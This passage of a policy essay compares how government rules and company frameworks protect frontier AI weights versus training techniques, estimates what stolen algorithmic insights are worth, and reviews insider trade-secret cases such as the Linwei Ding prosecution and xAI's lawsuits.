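President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI used a broader definition. It warned that foreign actors might seek "critical technical artifacts", meaning things that would "substantially lower the costs of recreating, attaining, or using powerful AI capabilities". This test depends on how much an asset would help whoever obtains it. Weights easily pass, a training recipe that halves the cost of a frontier model should too, and a valuable dataset or body of source code might.

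The memorandum also directed the committee that reviews foreign investments in US companies to consider whether a deal would give foreign actors access to training techniques, algorithmic improvements, critical technical artifacts or other proprietary insights. Because the memorandum listed techniques and artifacts separately, its drafters may not have regarded a technique as an artifact, but they wanted the committee to consider both.

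The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to estimate how much each asset would save a rival. A security team can easily tell whether a file contains model weights, but it is much harder to judge whether a researcher's notes would save a competitor $1 million or $100 million. The memorandum did not give a dollar threshold or impose a general security standard on private developers.

The memorandum's current status is also doubtful. On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for it, and three days later he ordered a review of actions taken under that order. Neither step revoked the memorandum by name, but companies can hardly treat it as a settled definition of what they must protect.

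### Export rules

Export rules also distinguish between weights and knowledge. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department introduced a rule that would have required licenses to export the weights of closed models, those with unpublished weights, if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule had exceptions for companies based in the US and certain allied countries. In May 2025, days before most companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

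Know-how comes under older export rules on "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use something. Under these rules, telling a foreign colleague in the US about a controlled technology may count as an export to that person's country. But the January 2025 rule added only model weights to the list of items that needed a license, with no comparable entry for unpublished techniques used to train frontier models.

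Export rules generally don't cover published information or the results of fundamental research, so an algorithmic insight falls outside them once a company publishes it. The January 2025 rule similarly exempted published weights. These exemptions are reasonable because a license can't keep public information from spreading, but they make the rules' coverage depend on what developers choose to publish. Even a strict license requirement would limit only when a company may share something abroad, without setting how well it must secure its servers against theft.

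### Which texts cover which assets

The table compares the main security provisions in each text. "Named" means the text identifies the asset or uses a phrase that plainly includes it, and "implied" means broader wording or a general security measure could protect the asset. A text that refers to stealing the model counts as naming the weights.

| Text | Model weights | Unreleased checkpoints | Algorithmic insights and training recipes | Source code | Training data |
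|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | Named | Named | Named | Named | Absent |
| Anthropic's policy, May 2025 | Named | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied |
| Anthropic's policy and roadmap, 2026 | Named | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied |
| OpenAI's framework, December 2023 | Named | Implied | Named | Implied | Absent |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Named | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied |
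| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 | Named | Implied | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| California's SB 53 | Named | Named | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Named | Implied | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| EU AI Act, including Recital 115 | Named | Implied | Named | Implied | Named |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Named | Named | Implied | Implied | Implied |
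| US national security memorandum, October 2024 | Implied | Implied | Named | Implied | Implied |
| US export rule on weights, January 2025 (withdrawn) | Named | Implied | Absent | Absent | Absent |

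## What a stolen algorithmic insight is worth

Under the US memorandum of October 2024, an asset is judged by how much it would save whoever obtained it. For model weights, the saving is roughly the cost of training an equivalent model. For an algorithmic insight, it depends on how much computing power (compute) the insight saves in each training run and how many models the thief trains. Researchers have measured how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed for training. Their estimates differ widely but are good enough for a rough calculation.

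### A finished model or a better way to build one

Someone who steals a frontier model's weights has a finished model immediately, whereas a stolen algorithmic insight is useless until somebody trains or improves a model with it. The insight can then help with every later model too, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call a "generative advantage". They think this advantage makes some insights strategically more valuable, in certain respects, than any single model.

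The commercial value of stolen weights falls over time because a well-equipped rival can train an equivalent model for less each year. GPT-4 cost an estimated $78 million to train. If better algorithms cut the necessary compute to a third every year, a developer who kept up with them could train a similar model for $26 million after one year, about $9 million after two and $3 million after three, even if chips never got cheaper. As Nevo pointed out, the weights' value falls much less for someone who wants to misuse the model.

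A stolen copy of the first model trained with RLHF, the technique in RAND's example of an early theft, would have been out of date within a few years, but developers kept using the technique. The thief's head start over other developers would have ended when the inventors published, so the value of a stolen insight depends on how long it stays secret as well as how large an improvement it brings.

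Some insights become useful to a thief almost as quickly as weights do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out techniques for fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding (software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps) because these are fairly cheap to apply. A small team could use one to improve a model that anyone can download, without paying for a full training run.

Stolen weights could also help a thief make further advances if the model were good enough at AI research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI employee who had complained to its board about security, wrote in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that stealing GPT-4 without its recipe would do little for China. He argued that companies needed to protect algorithmic secrets to the highest standard years before they needed to do so for weights. But he most feared the theft of a model that could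 automate AI research, because China could use it to catch up even from far behind. The weights of such a model would probably be worth more than any one insight, since the thief could use them to find new ones.

### How fast training gets cheaper

Researchers usually express progress in algorithms as a saving in compute. If a new technique gives the same performance with half the compute, its compute-equivalent gain is 2. A developer's effective compute is its actual compute multiplied by the gains from its techniques, which is the amount it would have needed for the same performance with the old techniques.

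The older of the two main estimates comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They analyzed 231 models published between 2012 and 2023 and compared how well each predicted the next word in Wikipedia articles and in an older collection of English text. They began with a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's error to its size and training data:

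L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the error, N is the number of weights, D is the amount of data, and the other letters are constants. The error falls as N or D grows. Ho and colleagues assumed that better algorithms make a model behave as if it had more weights and more data, and that this effect grows exponentially with publication year. They estimated the growth rate that best explained why newer models had lower error than expected from their size and data.

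On this estimate, the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency therefore grew about 2.7-fold a year, usually rounded to 3, with an interval of about 1.8 to 6.3. When Ho and colleagues pooled the ten versions of their model that predicted best, the halving time was 7.8 months and the interval widened to 1.5 to 17.6 months.

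The 2024 estimate covers only pretraining, the main training run, so it excludes gains from later steps such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The method also can't separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data, and a thief might get one without the other. Extrapolating the trend across 2014 to 2023 implies a total gain of about 22,000 times, but Ho and colleagues didn't observe a gain that large between any two models in their data, and they warned against relying on the extrapolation.

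The newer estimate is higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. The work came from the research organization Epoch AI, with two co-authors from Google DeepMind, which paid for it. They used a simpler formula:

C = k log F + b

C is a model's capability, and F is its training compute. The constant k describes how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. Estimating k required groups of models that a developer had trained with the same recipe at different sizes. Only three groups had enough data, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, with four models in each. Their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the annual gain was e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times.

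The estimate is very uncertain because k differs so much between the three model families. The central estimate is 5× a year with Llama, 4× with Llama 2 and 20× with Llama 3.1, and the full range is 1× to 50×. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. When they followed the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable ones, they got about 9× a year, with a range of 3× to 40×.

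The two estimates measure different things, so the higher figure is not evidence that progress has doubled in speed. The 2024 estimate measures progress in predicting text, while the 2025 estimate uses finished models' scores on tests that include difficult mathematics and science questions. The 2025 estimate also covers part of the period when developers introduced reasoning models. It better reflects what a rival would want to steal, but it is based on three model families from one company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a range of 2 to 6 times a year, based on a 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites published estimates from 3 to 60 times.

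Some evidence also supports a lower rate. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which innovations had produced the gains. They swapped modern components of a small transformer for older ones and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the transformer itself, reduced it by a factor of 7.9 compared with the LSTM, the main architecture for language before the transformer.

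Gundlach and colleagues estimated much bigger savings when they extrapolated to the larger training runs of 2023. At that scale, they put the total gain since 2012 at 3,360 times, or about 2.1 times a year. The switch to transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data accounted for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. They also cite the economist Parker Whitfill's argument that the 2024 estimate overstates the total gain by about ten times, because researchers tended to introduce better algorithms and bigger training runs at the same time. Spread over the same years, his correction would also lower the rate to a little over 2 times a year.

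Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a long way from models with at most 29 million weights. They also left out reinforcement learning and reasoning models, which other researchers have estimated to be equivalent to about a tenfold gain in pretraining compute. Companies have probably kept the most secrets in those areas since 2023, so I would not treat 2.1 as the best guess for what a thief could gain today.

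### What a year of secrets is worth in chips

Suppose a rival knows everything the leading developer knew when it trained its last model, but has only a tenth of the compute used to train it. The rival then steals the insights the leader found over the next m months. If algorithmic progress makes compute 3 times as effective each year, stealing these insights has the same effect as multiplying the rival's compute by 3^(m/12).

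Twelve months of insights therefore make the rival's chips go three times as far. The rival now has the equivalent of three-tenths of the leader's compute and still needs 3.3 times as much to match that last model. Closing the gap takes m months' worth of insights, where 3^(m/12) = 10, so m is about 25. If efficiency grows sixfold a year instead of threefold, m is about 15.

| Annual gain | Source of the rate | Shortfall after stealing 12 months of insights | Months of insights needed to close a tenfold gap |
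|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times | Gundlach and colleagues | 4.8 times | 37 |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, 2024, rounded | 3.3 times | 25 |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, 2025, main measure | 1.7 times | 15 |
| 9 times | Ho and colleagues, 2025, second measure | 1.1 times | 13 |

Seven months of insights would be enough at the top of the 2025 range, a gain of 50 times a year, but no amount would help at the bottom, where the factor is 1 and there is no improvement.

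Aschenbrenner claimed that algorithmic secrets could be worth as much to China as having 10 to 100 times more compute. He assumed that algorithmic efficiency grows about 3.2 times a year, with further gains from techniques applied after training. At 3 times a year, his range equals 25 to 50 months of insights, so American companies would need to hold two to four years of secrets that nobody else has found. He expected them to be years ahead by default, but if their lead is only a few months, his figures are much too high.

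The calculation also overstates the thief's position, because the leader can use the new insights too. Before the theft, the rival had a tenth of the leader's compute and year-old techniques, so its effective compute was a thirtieth of the leader's. The theft raises that only to a tenth.

Those shortfalls can be expressed as time behind the leader. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that training compute for frontier models grows about fivefold a year. Together with a threefold annual gain from algorithms, that raises effective compute about 15 times a year. If the rival's compute grew equally fast, a 30-fold shortfall would leave it about 15 months behind. The theft would cut the shortfall to tenfold and the lag to about 10 months. If the leak then stopped, the rival would fall back again unless it could find new insights as fast as the leader. A spy who stayed in place could keep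 the lag at about 10 months.

Several assumptions behind these figures are doubtful. The most generous is that all of a year's progress is secret. The measured rates include everything developers learned, and Aschenbrenner notes that they published nearly all of it until a couple of years before he wrote. He thought the leading companies had since stopped publishing their advances, which would make the secret share larger now, but a rival can still learn part of any year's progress without stealing it.

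The calculation also treats progress as smooth. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone was equivalent to a 7.2-fold increase in compute, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7, or nearly two years of average progress. A thief who stole the secrets of the year that produced it would have gained far more than one who stole the next year's. If a thief gets only some of the techniques, multiplying their separate gains doesn't reliably give their combined value. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains of the components they tested, the product was 21.7 times, compared with the 7.9 times they measured for all of them together.

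The value of a stolen insight may also depend on how much compute the thief has. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9 times to 29 times as they raised the performance target, which takes more compute to reach. If today's secrets behave the same way, a small group would get much less from them than the company that found them, while a state-backed rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would lose only part of the benefit.

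The measured rate of progress also depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues studied a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, which are transformers that use only some of their weights for each piece of text. They calculated that these models' gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their gain over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. Any serious rival already has the transformer, so a rate measured from 2012 may overstate what another year of secrets would add.

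This calculation may underestimate what a thief gains, because it counts only the compute an insight saves. Some insights may make possible what no affordable amount of compute could achieve with the old methods. Aschenbrenner expected developers to run short of training text and thought that whoever found a way around the shortage would have a decisive advantage. If he was right, 3^(m/12) greatly understates the value of the technique that gets around it.

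### What else the thief needs

A thief with a recipe still has to do the training run, which takes chips, suitable data and engineers who can get the code working on different machines. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore think the value of an insight varies much more from thief to thief than the value of weights does. A group that can't reproduce a whole system might still use a stolen technique to fix a specific weakness in its own system.

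A rival that wants to stay close to the frontier also has to find new insights, and for that it needs compute for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists this compute as one of several possible bottlenecks on algorithmic progress, along with human labor and the compute for running and training models. The more compute experiments need, the more a rival with few chips gains by stealing the results. It can make many of the same discoveries itself if the experiments need little compute, but theft may be the only way to get them if the experiments need a lot.

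*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) found evidence that the experiments behind algorithmic innovations have often needed little compute. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two openly available models, and estimated the compute originally used to develop each one. The experiments for the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips, less than a millionth of the 10^26 operations at which California's SB 53 starts to apply. About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, Nvidia chips that developers use by the thousand. Barnett concluded that US export controls on chips were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

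But the experiments are using more compute. Barnett found that the amount grew by about 2.5 times a year, excluding the quarter of innovations that needed almost none. If that continued, the typical innovation of 2028 would need 10^24 operations and about 1,000 H100s. His figures cover only experiments reported in papers, so they leave out failed attempts, most later tests on large models, and everything that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic never published. A thief with access to a company's internal results could avoid repeating many of the failed attempts.

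Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether AI companies can replace research compute with more researchers. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of chips and staff as relative prices changed between 2014 and 2024. An elasticity above 1 means companies can readily replace one with the other, while an elasticity near 0 means they need both in fixed proportions.

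Whitfill and Wu's two models gave opposite results. When they counted raw compute, the elasticity was 2.58, so a company short of chips could largely make up for it by hiring. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0. In that case, extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without extra chips. The data can't settle the question, because Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations and assumed, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always spent a third as much compute on research as on training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experimental compute out of its model, but acknowledges that a shortage of it could hold back progress.

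Small experiments can also mislead. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues trained small language models of two sizes with different combinations of techniques. Some techniques helped at both sizes and together cut the compute needed by a factor of up to 3.5. Others, which they had expected to help mainly in large models, made the smallest models worse and matched the baseline only as the models grew. A researcher with only a few chips might well have rejected these techniques. Learning that a technique works in a very large model could therefore be worth more to a rival than the description of the technique, which may already be public. A single sentence is also enough to pass that knowledge on.

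### DeepSeek-V3 as a test case

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, and many people took it as proof that good algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips and finished pretraining in less than two months. The full training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

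Sanderson and colleagues compare this with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 30.84 million hours on the more powerful H100 and performed no better. The ratio of about 11 to 1 would represent 26 months of progress at a gain of 3 times a year, yet Meta had released its model only five months earlier. Developers working at the same time can evidently have recipes that differ far more in efficiency than the average rate of progress would suggest. Sanderson and colleagues caution that the chips differed and that DeepSeek combined several improvements, so nobody can credit the whole difference to one technique. Inefficiency at Meta may also explain as much of the ratio as efficiency at DeepSeek.

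DeepSeek's reported chip-hours are plausible, though some observers doubted its figures. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard scaling formulas to estimate about 2.5 million chip-hours from the model's published size and amount of training data. DeepSeek's training run therefore followed the known relationship between a model's size and the compute needed to train it. Much of the saving came from a mixture-of-experts design, which does less computation for each word than an ordinary transformer with the same number of weights.

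The $5.6 million covers only the final training run, though it is often quoted as the price of the model. DeepSeek said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. That is an outside estimate, and DeepSeek could use the same hardware for other models and for serving customers, so the difference between the two figures is not the price of the recipe. Still, the final run was clearly a small part of what DeepSeek needed to develop the model, and a thief with the finished recipe could have skipped much of the rest.

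DeepSeek-V3 is weaker evidence about theft itself. Barnett attributes 5 of the 17 innovations he lists for the model to DeepSeek, and he thinks even that share is probably too high because developers tend to cite their own work. Outside researchers had published most of the others. So the model mainly shows what a strong team can do with public knowledge and its own research, and it doesn't show how much further stolen secrets would have taken the company. DeepSeek's chief executive said that the bans on shipping advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been.

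A thief who had copied DeepSeek's recipe before the company described it could have rented the chips for the final training run for about $5.6 million. The thief would also have needed a dataset comparable to the 14.8 trillion tokens of text DeepSeek trained the model on, which the company has never released.

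## How insights leave through people

The researchers who developed a training recipe can often explain it from memory, so a thief may not need to break into anything. An employee can copy files, join a competitor and use what they remember, reveal too much in conversation, or work secretly for a foreign government. Security levels designed for model weights give a company some chance of noticing copied files, but they do much less to protect what employees remember.

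### Why experts worry most about people

The experts in RAND's 2026 study consistently named human intelligence as the highest-priority threat to algorithmic insights. Human intelligence means getting secrets from people by paying, persuading, threatening or deceiving them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out employees who accidentally reveal something in a casual conversation or conference talk, which technical controls alone cannot prevent.

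The experts also rated obtaining secrets from former employees as feasible for every class of attacker, even OC1 amateurs with no access to the company. A former employee already has the knowledge and may pass it on to help their career, out of conviction or by accident. Some don't realize that what they know is secret. The attacker needs little skill because the company has already made the mistake, such as never telling departing staff what they must keep confidential.

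These ratings are expert judgments about what attackers could do, so they don't measure how many secrets companies lose this way. Court records don't reliably measure it either, because copying files leaves logs that a prosecutor can show to a jury, while a careless conversation usually leaves no record. The known cases therefore probably overstate the share of secrets that leave as files.

### Employees who copy files

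Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said he moved more than 500 confidential files from Google's network to his personal cloud account over about a year, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. At trial they focused on 105 documents, sorted into seven categories of trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*.

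The documents described Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that makes large numbers of chips work together. San Jose Inside's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* gives the fullest account of them and does not mention model weights. Most of the material concerned the hardware and software for training models, so the case is only indirect evidence about training recipes. Still, a rival could use this know-how, like an algorithmic insight, for every model it trained afterwards.

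A few months after the copying began, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered Ding a job as chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, which proposed to build systems for training large models. Prosecutors said he uploaded more Google documents when potential investors asked for more technical detail. They also said that while Ding was in China, he had an intern use his Google badge so that he would appear to be at the office.

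Ding pleaded not guilty. His lawyers said he had copied personal notes to help him remember his work. The Wire China reported that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the alleged secrets to anyone.

Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 and expanded the case with a new indictment in February 2025. On January 29, 2026, a jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven counts of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In June 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria refused to overturn the theft convictions. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and his start-up, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

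On August 20, Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He ruled that prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Ding applied to a Chinese government talent program, but not until later in 2023.

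On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years in prison. Ding must also pay about $189,000 in restitution and a fine, which is $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* (2026) but $2,500 according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). He is appealing his conviction.

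Controls on the weight store would not have detected this, because the documents were elsewhere on Google's network. The general security measures that come with a weight-based level might have helped, especially monitoring of uploads to personal accounts. But 500 files in a year is about ten a week, which an alarm for unusually large transfers could easily miss. An alarm that compared an employee's location with their badge records would have missed the trips to China if, as prosecutors said, somebody else was using the badge.

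In August, Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At the sentencing he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Both descriptions are worrying for a security team because, on the prosecution's account, one employee with little tradecraft copied documents for about a year at one of the world's richest technology companies.

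Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the February 2025 indictment of Ding to illustrate the risk from former employees. But Ding copied the files while Google still employed him, so the case is more relevant to how a company monitors its current staff. A former employee who takes no files is much harder to catch.

### Employees who change jobs

AI companies rarely publish figures on how many researchers they lose to each other, so the evidence is incomplete. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that Anthropic kept 80% of its new employees for at least two years, compared with 78% for Google DeepMind, 67% for OpenAI and 64% for Meta. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way.

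If 200 people know a company's main training techniques and they leave at the rate SignalFire found for OpenAI, about 66 will have left within two years. Some will have retired, gone to universities or started companies in other fields, and few will have known the whole training recipe, but even a small fraction of 66 is a lot of people for a company to lose track of.

Rivals also recruit specific people for what they know. In June 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, sent staff a memo naming 11 recruits to his new superintelligence group, most of them from OpenAI. He introduced them by the systems and techniques they had worked on for their previous employers. In January 2026, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, two co-founders of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, returned to OpenAI. Such moves are legitimate, and the new employer can benefit without anyone copying a file.

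Musk's company xAI has gone to court over this kind of loss. In August 2025 it sued a former senior engineer, Xuechen Li, for allegedly stealing trade secrets, and a month later it sued OpenAI. According to Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*, xAI originally claimed in the OpenAI suit that eight of its employees had taken confidential information, including source code for the Grok chatbot, when they left for OpenAI.

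Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI try again. She said xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI encouraged the employees to steal secrets or that they used stolen secrets in their new jobs.

xAI's revised complaint focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. According to CNA's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, xAI claimed that OpenAI wanted Grok 4's secrets because OpenAI lagged in reinforcement learning and post-training, which Li understood. OpenAI said that Li had never worked there and that it had never acquired xAI's secrets.

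Lin dismissed the revised case on June 15, 2026, and this time xAI may not refile it. She ruled that xAI had not shown that OpenAI got Li to reveal anything confidential, or that its engineers knew he might have. Companies routinely ask candidates about their previous work, she wrote, and a different ruling could make them liable whenever they did. xAI's separate suit against Li was still open then, and he denies wrongdoing.

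xAI's two suits are about source code and training techniques, and the reports on them do not mention model weights. Lin's rulings concern what OpenAI did, so they do not establish whether Li or anyone else took secrets from xAI. A company with strong weight security might notice a departing engineer downloading source code, but it would have no way to know what the engineer remembered or what they said in a job interview at another company.

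When researchers change companies, the secrets they take with them also become harder to protect from everyone else. Once two companies have a technique, a foreign intelligence service can steal it from whichever has the weaker security. The company that invented it could therefore lose it even after raising its own defenses to the highest level.

### Employees who say too much

Elicitation, or drawing secrets out through conversation, can work on loyal employees. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sorted the experts' comments by topic, they illustrated how easily an insight can spread by noting that someone could share it in a 30-minute call. They also recorded comments on the value of knowing what does not work. A researcher may see no harm in telling a friend that an approach wasted six months, but a competitor who heard this could save those six months.

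AI researchers are used to explaining their methods to strangers, and many of the questions they get are legitimate. Elicitation can also happen in a technical forum or chat group, where it is harder to know who is asking. A job interview may reveal even more, since candidates want to show how much they know. An intelligence service could pose as a recruiter and ask the same questions a real employer would.

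Security measures designed to protect model weights would not detect an employee revealing a secret in conversation, because the conversation may not involve a company device. Training can teach staff to recognize suspicious questions, but only if the company has told them which subjects are secret.

### Employees who work for a state

A foreign government can recruit an existing employee or get its own agent hired. RAND included both methods in its 2024 list of attacks on weights, so weight-based security levels put more emphasis on them than on careless talk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast two US spies, Ana Montes, who worked for a foreign government out of political conviction, and Robert Hanssen, who did it for money. A recruiter can also use blackmail, for instance by persuading someone to break what seems like a minor rule and then revealing to them that it was a serious crime.

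Planting an agent costs more and takes longer. The state finds or trains a strong candidate, who applies for a sensitive job in the normal way. Some states can use agents they trained long before they targeted the company.

Weight security would probably make the weights hard for either kind of spy to steal, and trying to access them without a good reason might set off an alarm. But a spy hired as a researcher has a good reason to read research documents. Their activity would look much like a colleague's, so the company might never discover the theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that planted agents are hard to detect even with much stricter controls than weight security requires, though staff vetting and travel limits could help.

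None of the public AI cases described here ended with a court finding that an employee worked for a state. Older cases in aviation and energy show how that can happen. UPI's *Ex-GE employee sentenced for stealing trade secrets for China* (2023) describes Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer at General Electric from 2008 to 2018. Prosecutors accused him of taking turbine designs and sending many of them to a relative and business partner in China. In 2022, a jury convicted him of conspiring to commit economic espionage, acquitted him on four other counts and could not agree on seven more. A judge sentenced him to two years in prison.

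Yanjun Xu was a Chinese intelligence officer whose job included recruiting people with access to such designs. According to the US Justice Department, he invited aviation experts to China, supposedly to give university lectures, and paid their travel costs. An ordinary professional invitation can thus turn into recruitment. In November 2022, a judge sentenced Xu to 20 years in prison.

Zheng's business and the alleged espionage overlapped so much that the jury struggled to separate them, and Chhabria faced a similar problem with Ding. An engineer who wants to start a company in China may seek government money there, as many founders do, without having stolen anything for the government. The Justice Department charged dozens of academics and professionals under its China Initiative, a program against Chinese economic espionage. It later dropped some of those cases, and it closed the program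 in 2022 after critics accused it of bias. An AI company that treated every employee with ties to China as a suspect would repeat that mistake and might drive away some of its best researchers.

### What trade-secret law protects

US law protects information as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and if it has economic value because other people don't know it. A training recipe can qualify, and so can the knowledge that an expensive method fails. The owner can sue anyone who acquires, uses or discloses the secret improperly, and the government can prosecute deliberate theft.

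Trade secret law requires a company to take reasonable steps to protect its secrets, so if a company lets thousands of employees read a recipe and never marks it as confidential, a defendant can argue that it was not really a secret. Ding's lawyers made an argument of this general kind but did not persuade the jury. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that they said the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret and that being a bad employee was not a crime.

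Trade-secret law lets a rival use the same technique if its researchers discover it independently or work it out by studying a lawfully obtained product. A company that sues therefore has to show where the rival got the technique, which is very difficult when people shared it in conversation. Two teams with similar training and the same published papers could easily arrive at the same technique.

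The hardest cases concern what an employee remembers. Memorizing a secret does not make it legal to use, but employees are free to take their general knowledge, skill and experience to a new job. Someone who spent three years training models at OpenAI can use their improved judgment about why training runs fail, but may not hand over the exact data mixture for an unreleased model. Other knowledge falls in between, such as a sense that one kind of reward works better than another in reinforcement learning. That could be ordinary expertise or the result of a secret experiment that cost millions of dollars, and the researcher may not know which a court would consider it.

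### Confidentiality agreements and non-competes

Companies use confidentiality agreements to make these duties clearer. An agreement can define what is confidential, require employees to return documents, and continue to apply after they leave. It also gives the company a contract to enforce when the information might not qualify as a trade secret. But it binds only the people who sign it, and the company can't enforce it against a breach it doesn't know about. California courts have also refused to enforce confidentiality terms so broad that they would stop people from working in their field.

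In *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk recommend extra monitoring when valuable employees sell their shares, interview elsewhere or hint that they may resign. They also advise companies to require sworn statements from departing employees and to have new hires confirm that they are not bringing a former employer's secrets. These steps might prevent a last-minute download and would make a later lawsuit easier. In Ding's case, they would have come too late to stop most of the copying, which ended months before he was pitching Zhisuan to investors in late 2023.

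A non-compete clause would give stronger protection by keeping an employee from joining a rival for some time. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, has made almost all such clauses void since 1872, and a law that took effect in 2024 extended the ban to clauses signed in other states. California courts also reject the argument that a person should not take a job because they would inevitably use their old employer's secrets there. Federal trade-secret law does not let a judge block a new job merely because of what the person knows.

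The rules are different elsewhere. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had non-competes of up to a year with some of its staff in Britain. If better algorithms make compute three times as effective each year, a researcher who returns to work after 12 months may bring techniques that are only a third as efficient as the leader's newest ones. The delay removes much of the advantage of getting the knowledge early, though the knowledge still has some value.

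California's ban on noncompete agreements also has important benefits. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that free movement of engineers helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology industry around Boston, because ideas spread quickly between companies. The ban also lets researchers leave an employer whose conduct they consider dangerous without giving up their profession for a year. Noncompete agreements might not help much against foreign espionage, since an employment contract is unlikely to deter someone willing to spy for another government.

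### When the beneficiary is abroad

Courts can order an American company to stop using a stolen technique, but they have little power over a company with no business or assets in the US. Foley's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* notes that lawsuits and prosecutions often fail when the people who benefit from a theft are overseas. In July 2026, after a 15-year prosecution, the Justice Department dropped economic espionage charges against the Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, and three of its subsidiaries. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* explains that the department can't bring the same charges again.

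The US government has also begun to use sanctions. In February 2026 it imposed the first ones under a 2022 law against intellectual property theft, and the State Department has also sanctioned Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Sanctions can make it harder for a company to get money, equipment and customers, which may discourage others from buying stolen secrets. They work best against businesses that need American banks or suppliers. A state laboratory that already has chips could keep using a training technique it has learned.

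## How insights spread through publications, products and rediscovery

Rivals can learn an algorithmic insight by reading a paper, examining a model that anyone may download, studying a product or making the same discovery themselves. They can also train a model on the outputs of another company's model, though this usually breaks that company's terms of use. None of these routes requires rivals to access a company's internal systems or recruit its staff. Security levels for weights do not address these routes, apart from some limits on how customers query a model.

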